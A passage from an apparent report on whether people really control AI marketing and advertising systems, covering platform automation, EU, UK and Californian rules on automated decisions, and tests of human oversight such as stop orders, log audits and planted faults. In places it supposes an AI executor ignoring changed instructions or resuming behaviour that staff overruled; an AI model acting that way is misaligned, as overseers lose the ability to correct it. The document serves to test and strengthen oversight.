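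Meta's separate terms for generated ads, dated 6 May 2024, still apply and tie responsibility more closely to what the advertiser does. They make an advertiser who uses or posts generated content solely responsible for deciding whether it is accurate and fit to publish. This rule suits a marketer who presses a button, reads five suggestions and picks one. It is harder to apply to Bookshop.org, which didn't know there was any generated content to judge. The proposed section would have settled such cases in Meta's favour.

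Rijo notes that other clauses cap Meta's liability at $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and that advertisers already agree to cover third-party claims against Meta. A shop that spent $5,000 on ads in those twelve months could recover at most $5,000 from Meta, even if an altered picture cost it far more in refunds.

Tracing requires the same person to be responsible for a change and to know about it. A contract can assign the responsibility, but it can't supply the knowledge. The proposed section would have made the advertiser responsible, while only Meta knew which features it had switched on.

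Meta could still bring back the section on AI unchanged, because most of the opposition to the paused terms came from publishers, who objected to a different part. That part would have let Meta's software collect content from the websites of businesses that use its services. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms* reports that on 28 October a court in Oslo temporarily barred Meta from enforcing the terms, in a case that ten Norwegian media groups had brought, and that Britain's competition regulator opened an investigation two days later. Meta told Digiday (*Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers’ collective pushback*) that it was merging overlapping terms and that advertisers would keep their controls over generative features. By 10 November it had set no new date for the terms. The British investigation also covers the existing terms, and its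 first phase is due to last until January 2027.

### Better results and retained control

The platforms mainly argue that their software gets better results when advertisers restrict it less. This is plausible, because a platform knows far more than an advertiser about who is likely to respond, and every exclusion removes some profitable opportunities.

Google reports that advertisers who use all of AI Max's features get on average 7% more conversions or conversion value, at a similar cost, than those who use only search term matching. The figure comes from Google's own data for 2026 and excludes retailers. It measures what generated text and Google's choice of page add to a campaign that already uses search term matching, not the effect of AI Max as a whole.

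Ryan's figures come from outside Google. In March 2026 he examined more than 250 campaigns and found that AI Max brought in a median of 13% more conversion value, relative to the rest of the campaign's revenue. Those conversions cost a median of 16% more than the campaign's baseline. The median return per euro matched the baseline, but returns ranged from 35% below it to 42% above. For a campaign that normally earns €4 per euro, that range is €2.60 to €5.68.

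Neither set of figures comes from an independent experiment. Ryan compared traffic that AI Max found with other traffic in the same campaigns, but some of the customers it found might have bought anyway, through another of the advertiser's ads or an unpaid search result. The 13% could overstate the gain. A better test would run the same campaign with and without AI Max on random halves of the audience and compare total orders and total cost. Uneven audiences, which spoil comparisons of two advertisements, matter less here because the advertiser wants to know how the whole arrangement performs on that platform.

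The evidence for Meta is weaker. The company says that changes to Andromeda in the third quarter of 2025 improved "ads quality" on Facebook by 14%, but this doesn't measure advertisers' sales. Daniel Johnson of the agency We Scale Startups has seen gains from some of Meta's automation but consistently worse results from its creative tools than from the systems he uses. Meta's advertising revenue grew by 26% in the quarter it reported in October 2026, and higher prices contributed more to this growth than additional ads did. More effective ads would raise prices, but so would more advertisers competing for the same space.

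If an experiment did show that AI Max raised the delivery app's orders by 10% at the same cost, the company might sensibly leave it on. But it still wouldn't have chosen the searches or read the headlines, and it might not be able to keep a disclaimer in place. Good results are a reason to accept less control, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the company still has it. Continued spending doesn't show that advertisers are content with their controls, either. AdExchanger quotes Jessica Gleim, a consultant who has run into Meta's errors, saying that Meta is "still the best platform" and "has the best data".

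### Auditing an account

Staff can check how much they still control by going through the account in a fixed order, starting with the defaults. The other results are hard to interpret until staff know which features were running. A monthly check seems reasonable, with an extra one whenever a platform announces an update.

1. **Defaults.** List every automated feature that is on, in each campaign, and mark the ones somebody chose. On Google, look at ad groups as well as campaigns, because search term matching has a setting at both levels. On Meta, check the menus for each ad and the account's setting for AI tests. Before February 2027, also check any Search campaign that uses the Display Network.
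2. **Matches.** Sort the searches by cost and read the top 200, then read 100 at random from the rest. Look for competitors' names, the company's own name in campaigns meant for new customers, and people who only want information. Block anything harmful immediately. For searches that are merely weak, wait until there are enough clicks to judge.
3. **Generated text and pictures.** Filter Google's asset report for "Google AI" and compare each price, offer and deadline with the real one. In Google Ads itself staff can remove these texts only one at a time, but the separate Google Ads Editor program can remove them in bulk. On Meta, look at the ad as it appears in each placement. The original file won't reveal a change like the one to Bookshop.org's ad.
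4. **Placements.** Compare the cost of each channel or placement with the limit staff set, including any limit of 0%. Then open the web pages that Google chose. A page of support articles may match a search perfectly and still sell nothing.
5. **Change history.** Both platforms keep a log of changes to an account. Match each entry with the person who decided on it, and ask the platform or the agency about any that nobody recognises. An update that alters a default might not appear as a change to a particular campaign, so staff should also save a dated copy of all settings and compare it with the previous month's.

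## What the law counts as human involvement

An audit of an advertising account shows who chose each setting, but the test in laws on automated decisions is whether a person took part in a decision about one individual. These laws apply only if the decision has serious consequences for that individual. Most marketing messages don't, but personalised credit, prices, jobs and housing can, because the software may then determine what someone can have and on what terms.

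Suppose the delivery app sends two notifications. One offers a lapsed customer 20% off groceries. The other tells another customer "You have €200 to spend now and pay back in 30 days", a limit that software set from that person's orders and past payments. Staff wrote both texts and chose the goals, but nobody looked at either customer's case.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary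 for a contract with her, or a law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, she can still ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result.

The grocery offer falls outside Article 22 because its effect is too small. EU data protection regulators say the same of most targeted advertising in their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018. They make an exception for advertising that exploits a weakness, such as repeated offers of expensive loans to someone already in financial difficulty. The customer also has a separate GDPR right to object to direct marketing, and if she objects, the app must stop using her data for it.

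The credit limit is very likely covered, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The app can't avoid this just by adding a person who clicks "approve". Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises the regulators' advice that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The 2018 guidelines add that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data.

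Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (full response in EDRi, 2026). An early draft by the member states seems to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White describes that position without mentioning Article 22 and reports that the European Parliament has yet to agree its own. The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a text.

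### When the score is the decision

Lenders often rely on a score from another company. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this practice in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

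The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

This matters if the delivery app buys credit scores from a supplier. If an employee confirms each limit but follows the score in 99 cases out of 100, the supplier may be taking the decision in the legal sense, even if its contract states that the client decides. The Court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

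*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the software had actually applied. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a complicated formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in seeing it against the company's interest in secrecy.

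The delivery app might tell a customer, "Without the two late payments in May, your limit would have been €200 instead of €50." Staff can give this explanation only if the software can work it out, so they should check that it can before they buy the software.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

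A British company may therefore let software set credit limits alone. It must tell customers about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Orders for halal food might reveal a customer's religion, and orders for gluten-free food might reveal a health condition, which is a good reason to keep both out of a credit model.

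The new articles treat a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026. For involvement to be meaningful, a person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer needs discretion to change the decision and training in how the system works and where it fails, and should take into account the data behind the decision. Every decision must be reviewed in this way before it applies to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement.

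If the delivery app made 600 credit decisions a day and a proper review took ten minutes, it would need 17 reviewers working six hours each to review them all. Without them, it has to treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards. The ICO describes a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that this process lacks meaningful human involvement. A review on request is one of the safeguards, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one.

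The ICO also distinguishes a system's decisions from rules that people have already made. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects a card is only applying the business's decision. Similarly, when the executor withholds a wine offer from a minor, it applies a decision that staff made. But when it picks groceries over restaurants for a customer because of her history, it evaluates personal information, which the ICO counts as making a decision. "Humans lead, AI executes" therefore describes the hard limits but not the choices the executor makes within them.

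The nearest example to the grocery notification is a video service's programme recommendation, which the ICO calls a solely automated decision that is unlikely to affect anyone significantly. The same is true of most of the executor's messages. They are exempt from the rules because they have little effect, so a supplier can't cite the exemption as evidence that people control them.

Some marketing does affect people significantly. The ICO's list of effects that may be significant includes nudging teenagers towards unhealthy eating when profiling shows they are susceptible. A delivery app could do this with burger offers. The list also includes dynamic pricing. If a company can't reliably tell which people a decision affects significantly, the ICO wants it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

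All this is the regulator's draft reading of the statute. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) described the guidance as not yet final. The ICO must also write a code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

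### California

California regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that this means using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

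The duties apply only to significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The definition excludes advertising, as Clearwater notes in *CCPA's New Era*. Earlier drafts mentioned behavioural advertising, but the California Privacy Protection Agency removed it, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must give consumers notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out.

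The grocery notification is plainly advertising. So is a banner inviting customers to apply for credit, even if the executor chooses who sees it. Granting or refusing the credit is a lending decision. The message announcing a €200 limit both advertises credit and conveys a lending decision, but announcing the decision in a notification probably wouldn't turn it into advertising.

The exclusion presumably also covers the advertisement for couriers that hardly any women see. California law counts hiring as a significant decision, but not choosing who hears about the job.

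### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats job advertisements differently, listing AI that places targeted ones as a high-risk use. It also lists AI that judges whether someone is creditworthy. The courier advertisement and the credit limit could therefore both come under Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the grocery notification would not. A company that uses ordinary marketing software to judge creditworthiness may also take on the duties of the system's provider.

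Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

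These duties don't apply yet. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that amendments to the AI Act were adopted on 29 June 2026. The new dates, given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

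For the two notifications, the results are:

| | 20% off groceries | A credit limit of €200 |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Outside, unless it exploits a vulnerable customer | Inside; needs consent, a contract or a law |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Usually outside; a susceptible teenager may be an exception | Inside; permitted with safeguards |
| California | Outside, as advertising | Inside, as lending |
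| EU, AI Act | Not high-risk | High-risk if AI judges creditworthiness; duties from December 2027 |

### What the human must be able to do

The four regimes ask for similar things:

| | Competence | Authority | Information | Influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Enough to change the decision | To change it | All relevant data | Actual, not routine approval |
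| UK draft guidance | Trained in the system's logic, limits and risks | To alter the decision | The data and factors behind it | Before every decision applies |
| California | Can interpret the output | To make or change the decision | The output and anything else relevant | The decision follows the reviewer's analysis |
| AI Act | Understands the system's limits and automation bias | To reverse the output or stop the system | Enough to interpret the output | Able to intervene, but not bound to review each case |

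A reviewer can have everything listed in this table and still miss most of the difficult errors, as people did in the experiments on oversight. None of the regimes sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could show that it had trained its reviewers and given them authority without knowing whether they ever improve a decision.

### The person who sets the goals

The delivery app's head of customer retention chose the reward, sets the limits and reads the monthly segment report. She understands the system and can change or stop it, so she has the competence and the authority. But she doesn't look at individual customers' data, and she can't correct a credit limit before it takes effect because she doesn't know about it. She would not count as involved in that decision under the European guidelines or the British and Californian tests. The ICO excludes people who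 only design or build a system, since their work ends long before the system decides anything about a particular customer.

In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents and set out what it currently expects of companies that use them. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that companies must look at the whole chain of an agent's decisions, because several small decisions can add up to a significant effect. Human input at one point in the chain isn't necessarily meaningful involvement. For example, a €5 discount is trivial, but if the executor gives it to one customer every week and never to another, the difference after a year is €260. Nobody decided on that difference, and the head of customer retention would see only the average discount for each segment.

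According to the ICO, a company that decides on an agent's permissions and access controls may count as a *controller*, the party responsible for how personal data are used. The company behind the delivery app can therefore be liable for what its executor does under terms its staff set, although setting those terms doesn't count as taking part in any of the decisions.

Article 14 comes closest to covering her role, because someone who reads totals can notice anomalies. But it contains no test of whether the reward matches what the company wants, whether the segment report includes the harm, or how soon anyone acts on it. It also doesn't apply to the grocery notification.

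More human involvement in individual decisions wouldn't always help either. A reviewer could meet all of the ICO's criteria for every showing of the courier advertisement and still miss the skew across showings. Meta's 2022 settlement over housing advertisements did address aggregate results, but it binds only Meta.

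## How to test a claim that people are in control

None of these laws requires a company to show that its executor does what the head of customer retention tells it to do. A prospective buyer, an auditor or a board member can check this in a month or two, given access to the system, its records and the people who run it. Seven tests cover most of what suppliers promise:

| Test | Evidence to ask for | What counts as failure |
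|---|---|---|
| Change an instruction for a random half of users | Daily behaviour in both halves, before and after | No difference, or one that appears only after the next segment report |
| Search the log for acts outside the limits | The log, the limits in force at each send, and delivery records from the email and text providers | One breach of a hard limit, or a delivered message that the log lacks |
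| Ask the named owner to explain 50 decisions | For each, the propensity, the customer's data and the guidance at the time | The owner can't explain it, or nobody could have changed it |
| Give a stop order | The time of the order and of the last message sent | The last message goes out later than agreed, or only the supplier can stop the system |
| Leave the system alone for 48 hours | Everything it sent, spent and changed | Something went out that a person was supposed to approve, or an alarm reached nobody |
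| Count the settings the supplier changed unasked | Dated copies of all settings | A change reached customers before anyone at the company agreed to it |
| Find the last time a person overruled the system | The date, the person, the reason and what the system did next | There is no such case and a planted fault gets through, or the old behaviour came back |

The outsider should fix the thresholds in writing beforehand, such as how long a stop may take. Otherwise almost any result can pass.

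### Changing an instruction

Suppose staff at the delivery app think students get too many discounts. They raise the penalty on discounts for a random half of the students and expect the share of messages with a discount to fall from 40% to 25%. Each half gets about 50,000 messages a day, so a one-point gap between the halves on a single day would rarely arise by chance. If the gap is two points after a day and 14 after two weeks, the executor is responding to the penalty, though slowly. If the gap is still one point after a month, the penalty hardly affects what the executor chooses. Douyin's engineers found a similar fault when they raised their model's target and its plans barely changed.

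As in a trial of the action library, each half's executor must learn only from its own customers. Staff should also test a hard limit, such as no messages after nine, which ought to take effect from the next choice. Afterwards they restore the old instruction and see whether the gap between the halves closes. If it doesn't, the executor has learned something that staff can't easily undo.

How quickly a revision must take effect depends on how often people inspect the results. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that if a revision takes effect too slowly, the next inspection will cover behaviour from before the change. If staff review a segment report every month and the executor needs three weeks to adjust, they will mostly be judging the transition. The delay should be measured from when somebody decides on the change, because the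 company may take longer to act than the executor takes to adjust. Facebook could have lowered the weight of comments in its ranking at any time, but took four years to do it.

It also helps to ask staff to predict the effect of their guidance before testing it. A marketer who expects a fall of 15 points and gets a fall of one point has less control than she thought. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partly automated driving, combines questionnaires on drivers' experience of control with measures of behaviour.

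### Searching the log

Code can check every decision in the log against caps, permitted hours and eligibility rules, and checking 2 million decisions a day takes little computing power. A sample is necessary when a person has to judge each case, for example to decide whether a message is misleading, or when the supplier won't hand over the whole log.

Suppose the outsider checks 3,000 random decisions and finds no violation. If a share p of all decisions breaks a limit, the chance of finding none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty is

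p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

So at 95% confidence, the executor could still be breaking a limit in as many as one decision in a thousand, or 2,000 of its 2 million decisions a day. To rule out more than 20 violations a day, the outsider would need to check about 300,000 decisions and find none. A supplier who reports "no violations found" should therefore say how many decisions it checked.

This calculation assumes that the reader recognises every violation. If she catches only 60% of them, the possible rate rises to about 0.17%, or 3,300 a day.

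The outsider should draw the sample from the providers' delivery records and then look up each message in the log, because a sample drawn from the log would miss any message that was never logged. *From automation to autonomy*, a guide from Insider One, a company that sells marketing agents, advises buyers to insist on an audit trail they can retrieve outside the supplier's dashboard. A log may also show no breaches only because nothing tested the limits. A test account with a long history of Friday wine orders and a tick in the "no alcohol offers" box would test them.

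### Fifty decisions and their owner

The outsider picks 50 decisions at random and, for each one, asks the named owner why the customer got that message and who could have changed it beforehand. If the executor chooses by lottery, a good answer might be: "She had a 70% chance of getting a grocery offer because customers like her respond to them. I could have withdrawn the offer from students." An answer like "The AI thought she'd like it" is inadequate because it doesn't explain the decision.

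People can invent a plausible reason for almost any message. If the owner says a customer got a grocery offer because she had browsed groceries, an analyst can delete the browsing from a copy of the customer's record and compute the propensities again. If the owner is right, the chance of a grocery offer should fall. The outsider can also add five fake decisions, such as messages the executor had less than a 1% chance of sending. An owner who explains these as fluently as the real ones is probably guessing. Even if she explains all 50 real decisions well, she might be unable to explain up to 6% of all decisions.

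The answer to "who could have changed it" may be true only on paper. The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this to AI and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers sign off. If the executor's supplier drafts 200 subject lines and the owner approves 198, the owner has formal authority over the list. Asking which lines she wanted that weren't on it helps test whether she also has real authority.

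When nobody can account for a decision, the outsider should find out which part of the process failed. Baum and colleagues trace failures to different people. If the guidance never mentioned the matter, or nobody read the results, the people who give guidance are at fault. If the software couldn't represent what they wanted, or didn't follow the guidance, the supplier is responsible. A contract that makes the client responsible for everything obscures this distinction.

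### Stopping the system and leaving it alone

An outsider picks a moment that staff don't know in advance and asks the person on duty to stop one segment. The test measures the time from that request to the last message in the providers' records. When the whole executor has to be stopped, each minute of delay means about 2,400 more messages.

The quick rollback a supplier promises lets staff restore earlier settings, but it can't recall messages that customers have already received. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists sending an external email and deleting a database as examples of irreversible actions.

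Under Insider One's 48-hour test, a system is autonomous if it goes on adjusting budgets, sending messages or regrouping customers when nobody logs in for two days. If it queues its actions and waits, it is automation. As worded, the test would also classify some very simple software as autonomous. For example, an email set to go out three hours after a customer abandons a basket is sent even if nobody logs in, although a person decided everything about it. The outsider should therefore look for choices that nobody had made in advance, such as a new budget split or a changed propensity.

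A system can keep running unattended without failing the test. Jeunen and colleagues reported that the delivery app's executor kept learning for seven months after the marketers stopped managing it. That is consistent with a claim that people set the terms, but it would disprove a claim that the AI decides nothing. The two days also let the outsider cut off the eligibility data for a small test segment at night and see whether sending pauses and whether anyone is alerted.

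### Changed settings and overruled decisions

The outsider counts unrequested changes by comparing copies of all settings from the first and last day of the test and asking who decided on each change. A new version of the learning algorithm or the language model also counts as a change, even if it doesn't appear on any settings page. Earlier test results apply only to the version the outsider tested.

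The last test requires a real case in which a person overruled the system, with a date and a reason. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that declaring oversight doesn't prove it, and calls for rejection and correction rates, the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend. It also warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight.

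A low rejection rate is just as hard to interpret because, as Kasneci and Kasneci note, reviewers who approve nearly everything unchanged may have a very good system or may be approving without really checking. To help tell which, the outsider can put a message with a false deadline into the approval queue, blocked from sending. If the reviewers approve it, a year without a rejection does not show that the system is good. The outsider should also check how long the last overruling lasted. If staff withdrew a message in March and the executor was sending a near copy in April, the withdrawal achieved very little.

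### What suppliers claim, and which tests apply

Suppliers use "control" and "autonomy" for much the same division of labour. Iterable says the marketer is in control and describes the split as "you own the intent, the system owns the volume". Klaviyo describes people setting goals, brand rules and approval checkpoints, but calls the result autonomous marketing. In the consultancy BCG's description, people approve the content and "fully autonomous agents" deliver it within guardrails. Sorting these claims by what would have to be true for each to hold is more useful than sorting them by label.

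The most common claim is that people set the terms. Optimove also claims that people can see why the system made its decisions, and promises reports on who was eligible, whom the system excluded and why one campaign took precedence over another. In an example from Iterable, conversions dip on a Tuesday and staff learn that the model had moved messages to an hour when few people respond. That explanation could be wrong, but staff could test whether the hour caused the dip by moving the messages back for a random half of customers.

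Iterable also says that marketers can step in and override a decision. Ongage's *The Approval Gate* makes the boldest claim, describing an email marketing AI that "decides nothing that ships". Ongage suggests asking suppliers what their tool can never do, even if a customer asks. Its own answer starts with destructive operations and overriding the do-not-contact list. An outsider can test such an answer by asking the tool to do one of the things it rules out. Mastercard advertises marketing agents "with people approving the work at every step", but the same page offers an AI that talks with shoppers, and nobody could practically approve each reply before the shopper reads it.

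| Claim | Tests it needs | Result that would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| People set the terms | Changed instruction, log search, settings count | Behaviour ignores the terms, or the supplier changes them |
| People can see why | Fifty decisions, with the fakes and the recomputed propensities | The owner's reasons make no difference to the choice |
| People can step in | Stop order, last overruling | The system can't stop in time, or resumes its old behaviour |
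| The AI decides nothing | 48 hours, and a search for messages without an approval | One message that nobody approved |

The last claim is the easiest to disprove and the only one that a single case can settle. It can't be true of an executor that picks a message for each of 7.9 million people, though it could still be true of a tool that drafts one newsletter for everybody.

### Three arrangements

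The tests give different results for a company's own channels with an approved library, an advertising platform, and a system that writes its own messages. "Unknown" means that the suppliers' published accounts don't give enough information to decide, so someone would have to inspect the system.

| Test | Own channels, approved library | Advertising platform | System that writes its own messages |
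|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instruction | Feasible; speed unknown | Feasible for some settings, but Google's channel limits are only best effort | Feasible with many repetitions; reliability unknown |
| Log search | Feasible; violation rate unknown | Advertisers see totals, not single decisions | Feasible, but people must read the texts; error rate unknown |
| Fifty decisions | Feasible if the log holds propensities | Not feasible for the advertiser | Feasible for the choice of message, harder for its wording |
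| Stop order | Time unknown | Time unknown | Time unknown |
| 48 hours | Continues | Continues | Continues, possibly with texts nobody has read |
| Unrequested changes | Number unknown | Several advertisers have reported them | Number unknown; includes new model versions |
| Last overruling | Unknown | Advertisers do opt out, and some say features came back | Unknown |

The company with its own channels can run every test. Abboud and colleagues say that marketers stop making decisions about individual users while "retaining control over the action space". The log search could confirm this modest claim by showing that every message came from the approved library. The published trials of this software measure lift and engagement. They don't report how quickly the executor follows a changed instruction or how often it breaks a rule, which a buyer worried about control would want to know.

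An advertiser has fewer options. It can exclude a search word, pause a campaign or compare saved settings, so it can test whether people can step in and whether some of the terms hold. It can't find out why one person saw an advertisement, because only the platform has the record, so its marketing manager would fail the test of 50 decisions however competent she was. Outsiders can't tell whether the reported cases of unrequested changes are typical, because only the platforms could count such changes.

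The main problem in testing a system that writes its own messages is that each test must be repeated many times. AdExchanger's opinion piece *For Agentic Advertising To Work* observes that a language model asked the same question five times will give five different answers. Suppose staff forbid the model to promise a delivery time, and it complies in ten trial runs. At 95% confidence, it could still break the rule in up to 26% of messages. If it complied in 3,000 runs, that limit would fall to 0.1%, but reading that many messages at 15 seconds each takes twelve and a half hours.

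Aampe's *Why personalization isn’t a rule you write; it’s a system you run* describes agents that generate "hundreds or thousands" of messages while businesses "still control tone, voice, and values". Staff can test control of tone by changing the instruction from playful to sober for half the customers, then asking readers to sort the messages into playful and sober without knowing which half received them. Control of values is harder to test because someone must first decide which messages would violate them.

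### Whether delegation is control

Suppose the delivery app passes all seven tests. People still disagree about whether its staff control the executor.

Baum and colleagues make the best case that people are in control. They draw on the management writer Peter Drucker's view of delegation, in which a manager sets goals and constraints beforehand, stays out of the work while it is being done, and then assesses the result. They also draw on Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automatic machinery. In his account, a supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. The more the machine does, the less the supervisor can monitor without losing the benefit of automation, so her effort shifts to planning and learning. On this view, the head of customer retention controls the executor much as she controls a department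 whose letters she doesn't read.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with staff. An employee learns a company's purposes from training and colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she sees why something matters, but an executor has no such background. An employee whose bonus depended on orders within a day of a message would notice that payday customers come back anyway, and might mention it. Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question the "zone of indifference", and for the executor this includes every instruction its code accepts.

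Software is also easier to test than a department of employees, though. People can give a random half of its work a different instruction and measure the difference the next day, or recompute why it chose one letter over another. A manager can't do either with her staff, but she can talk to them, and these tests can partly replace that conversation.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the language of humans "in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing, which means making a product sound better for the environment than it is. Their argument also starts from Sheridan's diagram of a remotely operated machine, where information flows from sensors to a person and instructions flow back to the motors, so the person is part of a loop. A colleague who is kept "in the loop" gets information but normally isn't expected to act. Wilson and colleagues say that talk of humans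 in loops confuses these two meanings, and that decision systems lack the kind of return path Sheridan drew for instructions.

The delivery app does have such a path, because staff can change the guidance after reading a segment report. But Wilson and colleagues also say that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight", and this applies to the executor. It can learn from clicks which message earns more reward, but not whether the reward itself is wrong. A head of customer retention isn't governing if she only reads the segment report every month and never changes anything.

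Tracking, the condition that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, helps settle part of the dispute. Baum and colleagues interpret it in a way much like the first test, requiring the system's behaviour to change when the guidance changes. If an executor passes, the delegation side has a good answer to the charge of humanwashing. But passing doesn't show that the guidance expresses the right reasons. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose AI secretary declines meetings. Each refusal is sensible, because the slot is taken or the request came late, but over a week most of the refusals go to her own students, whom she considers a priority. Similarly, the executor could respond within a day when the delivery app lowers its discount penalty, while the app still pays payday customers to do what they would have done anyway.

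Baum and colleagues also require guidance to take the form of reasons that people can inspect and revise, a condition the delivery app may not meet. They reject a system whose reasons are hidden behind an opaque target, even if it behaves correctly. A reward built from dozens of event weights is close to such a target. A written record of why staff chose each weight would help, but the executor wouldn't use it.

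Tracing, the condition that someone understands the system and answers for it, is harder for both sides. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets the guidance must answer for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons, not necessarily accepting blame. Wilson and colleagues worry that naming a human lets a company avoid accountability. The test of 50 decisions can distinguish a responsible owner from someone who is only named as one. But Baum and colleagues limit their argument to a single person supervising a system, and say it needs more work before it covers several people or an institution. Theirs is the best defence of delegation, but it doesn't yet cover the delivery app, which has a head of customer retention, a team of writers and an outside supplier.

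Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect any human in a decision process has, and what evidence there is for that effect. The eleven-month trial offers some evidence that marketers increase the number of notifications people open. But a team could improve performance in this way without ever correcting a harmful message.

Wilson and colleagues remark that hardly anyone describes the people affected by a system as "in the loop", and Baum and colleagues say these people need recognised standing to challenge what it did. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, the number of complaints is a poor measure of whether people can challenge a system, because they may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences. An outsider can complain from a test account about a misleading discount, then record how long the reply takes, whether a person looked at the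 case, and whether the same offer goes out again the following week.
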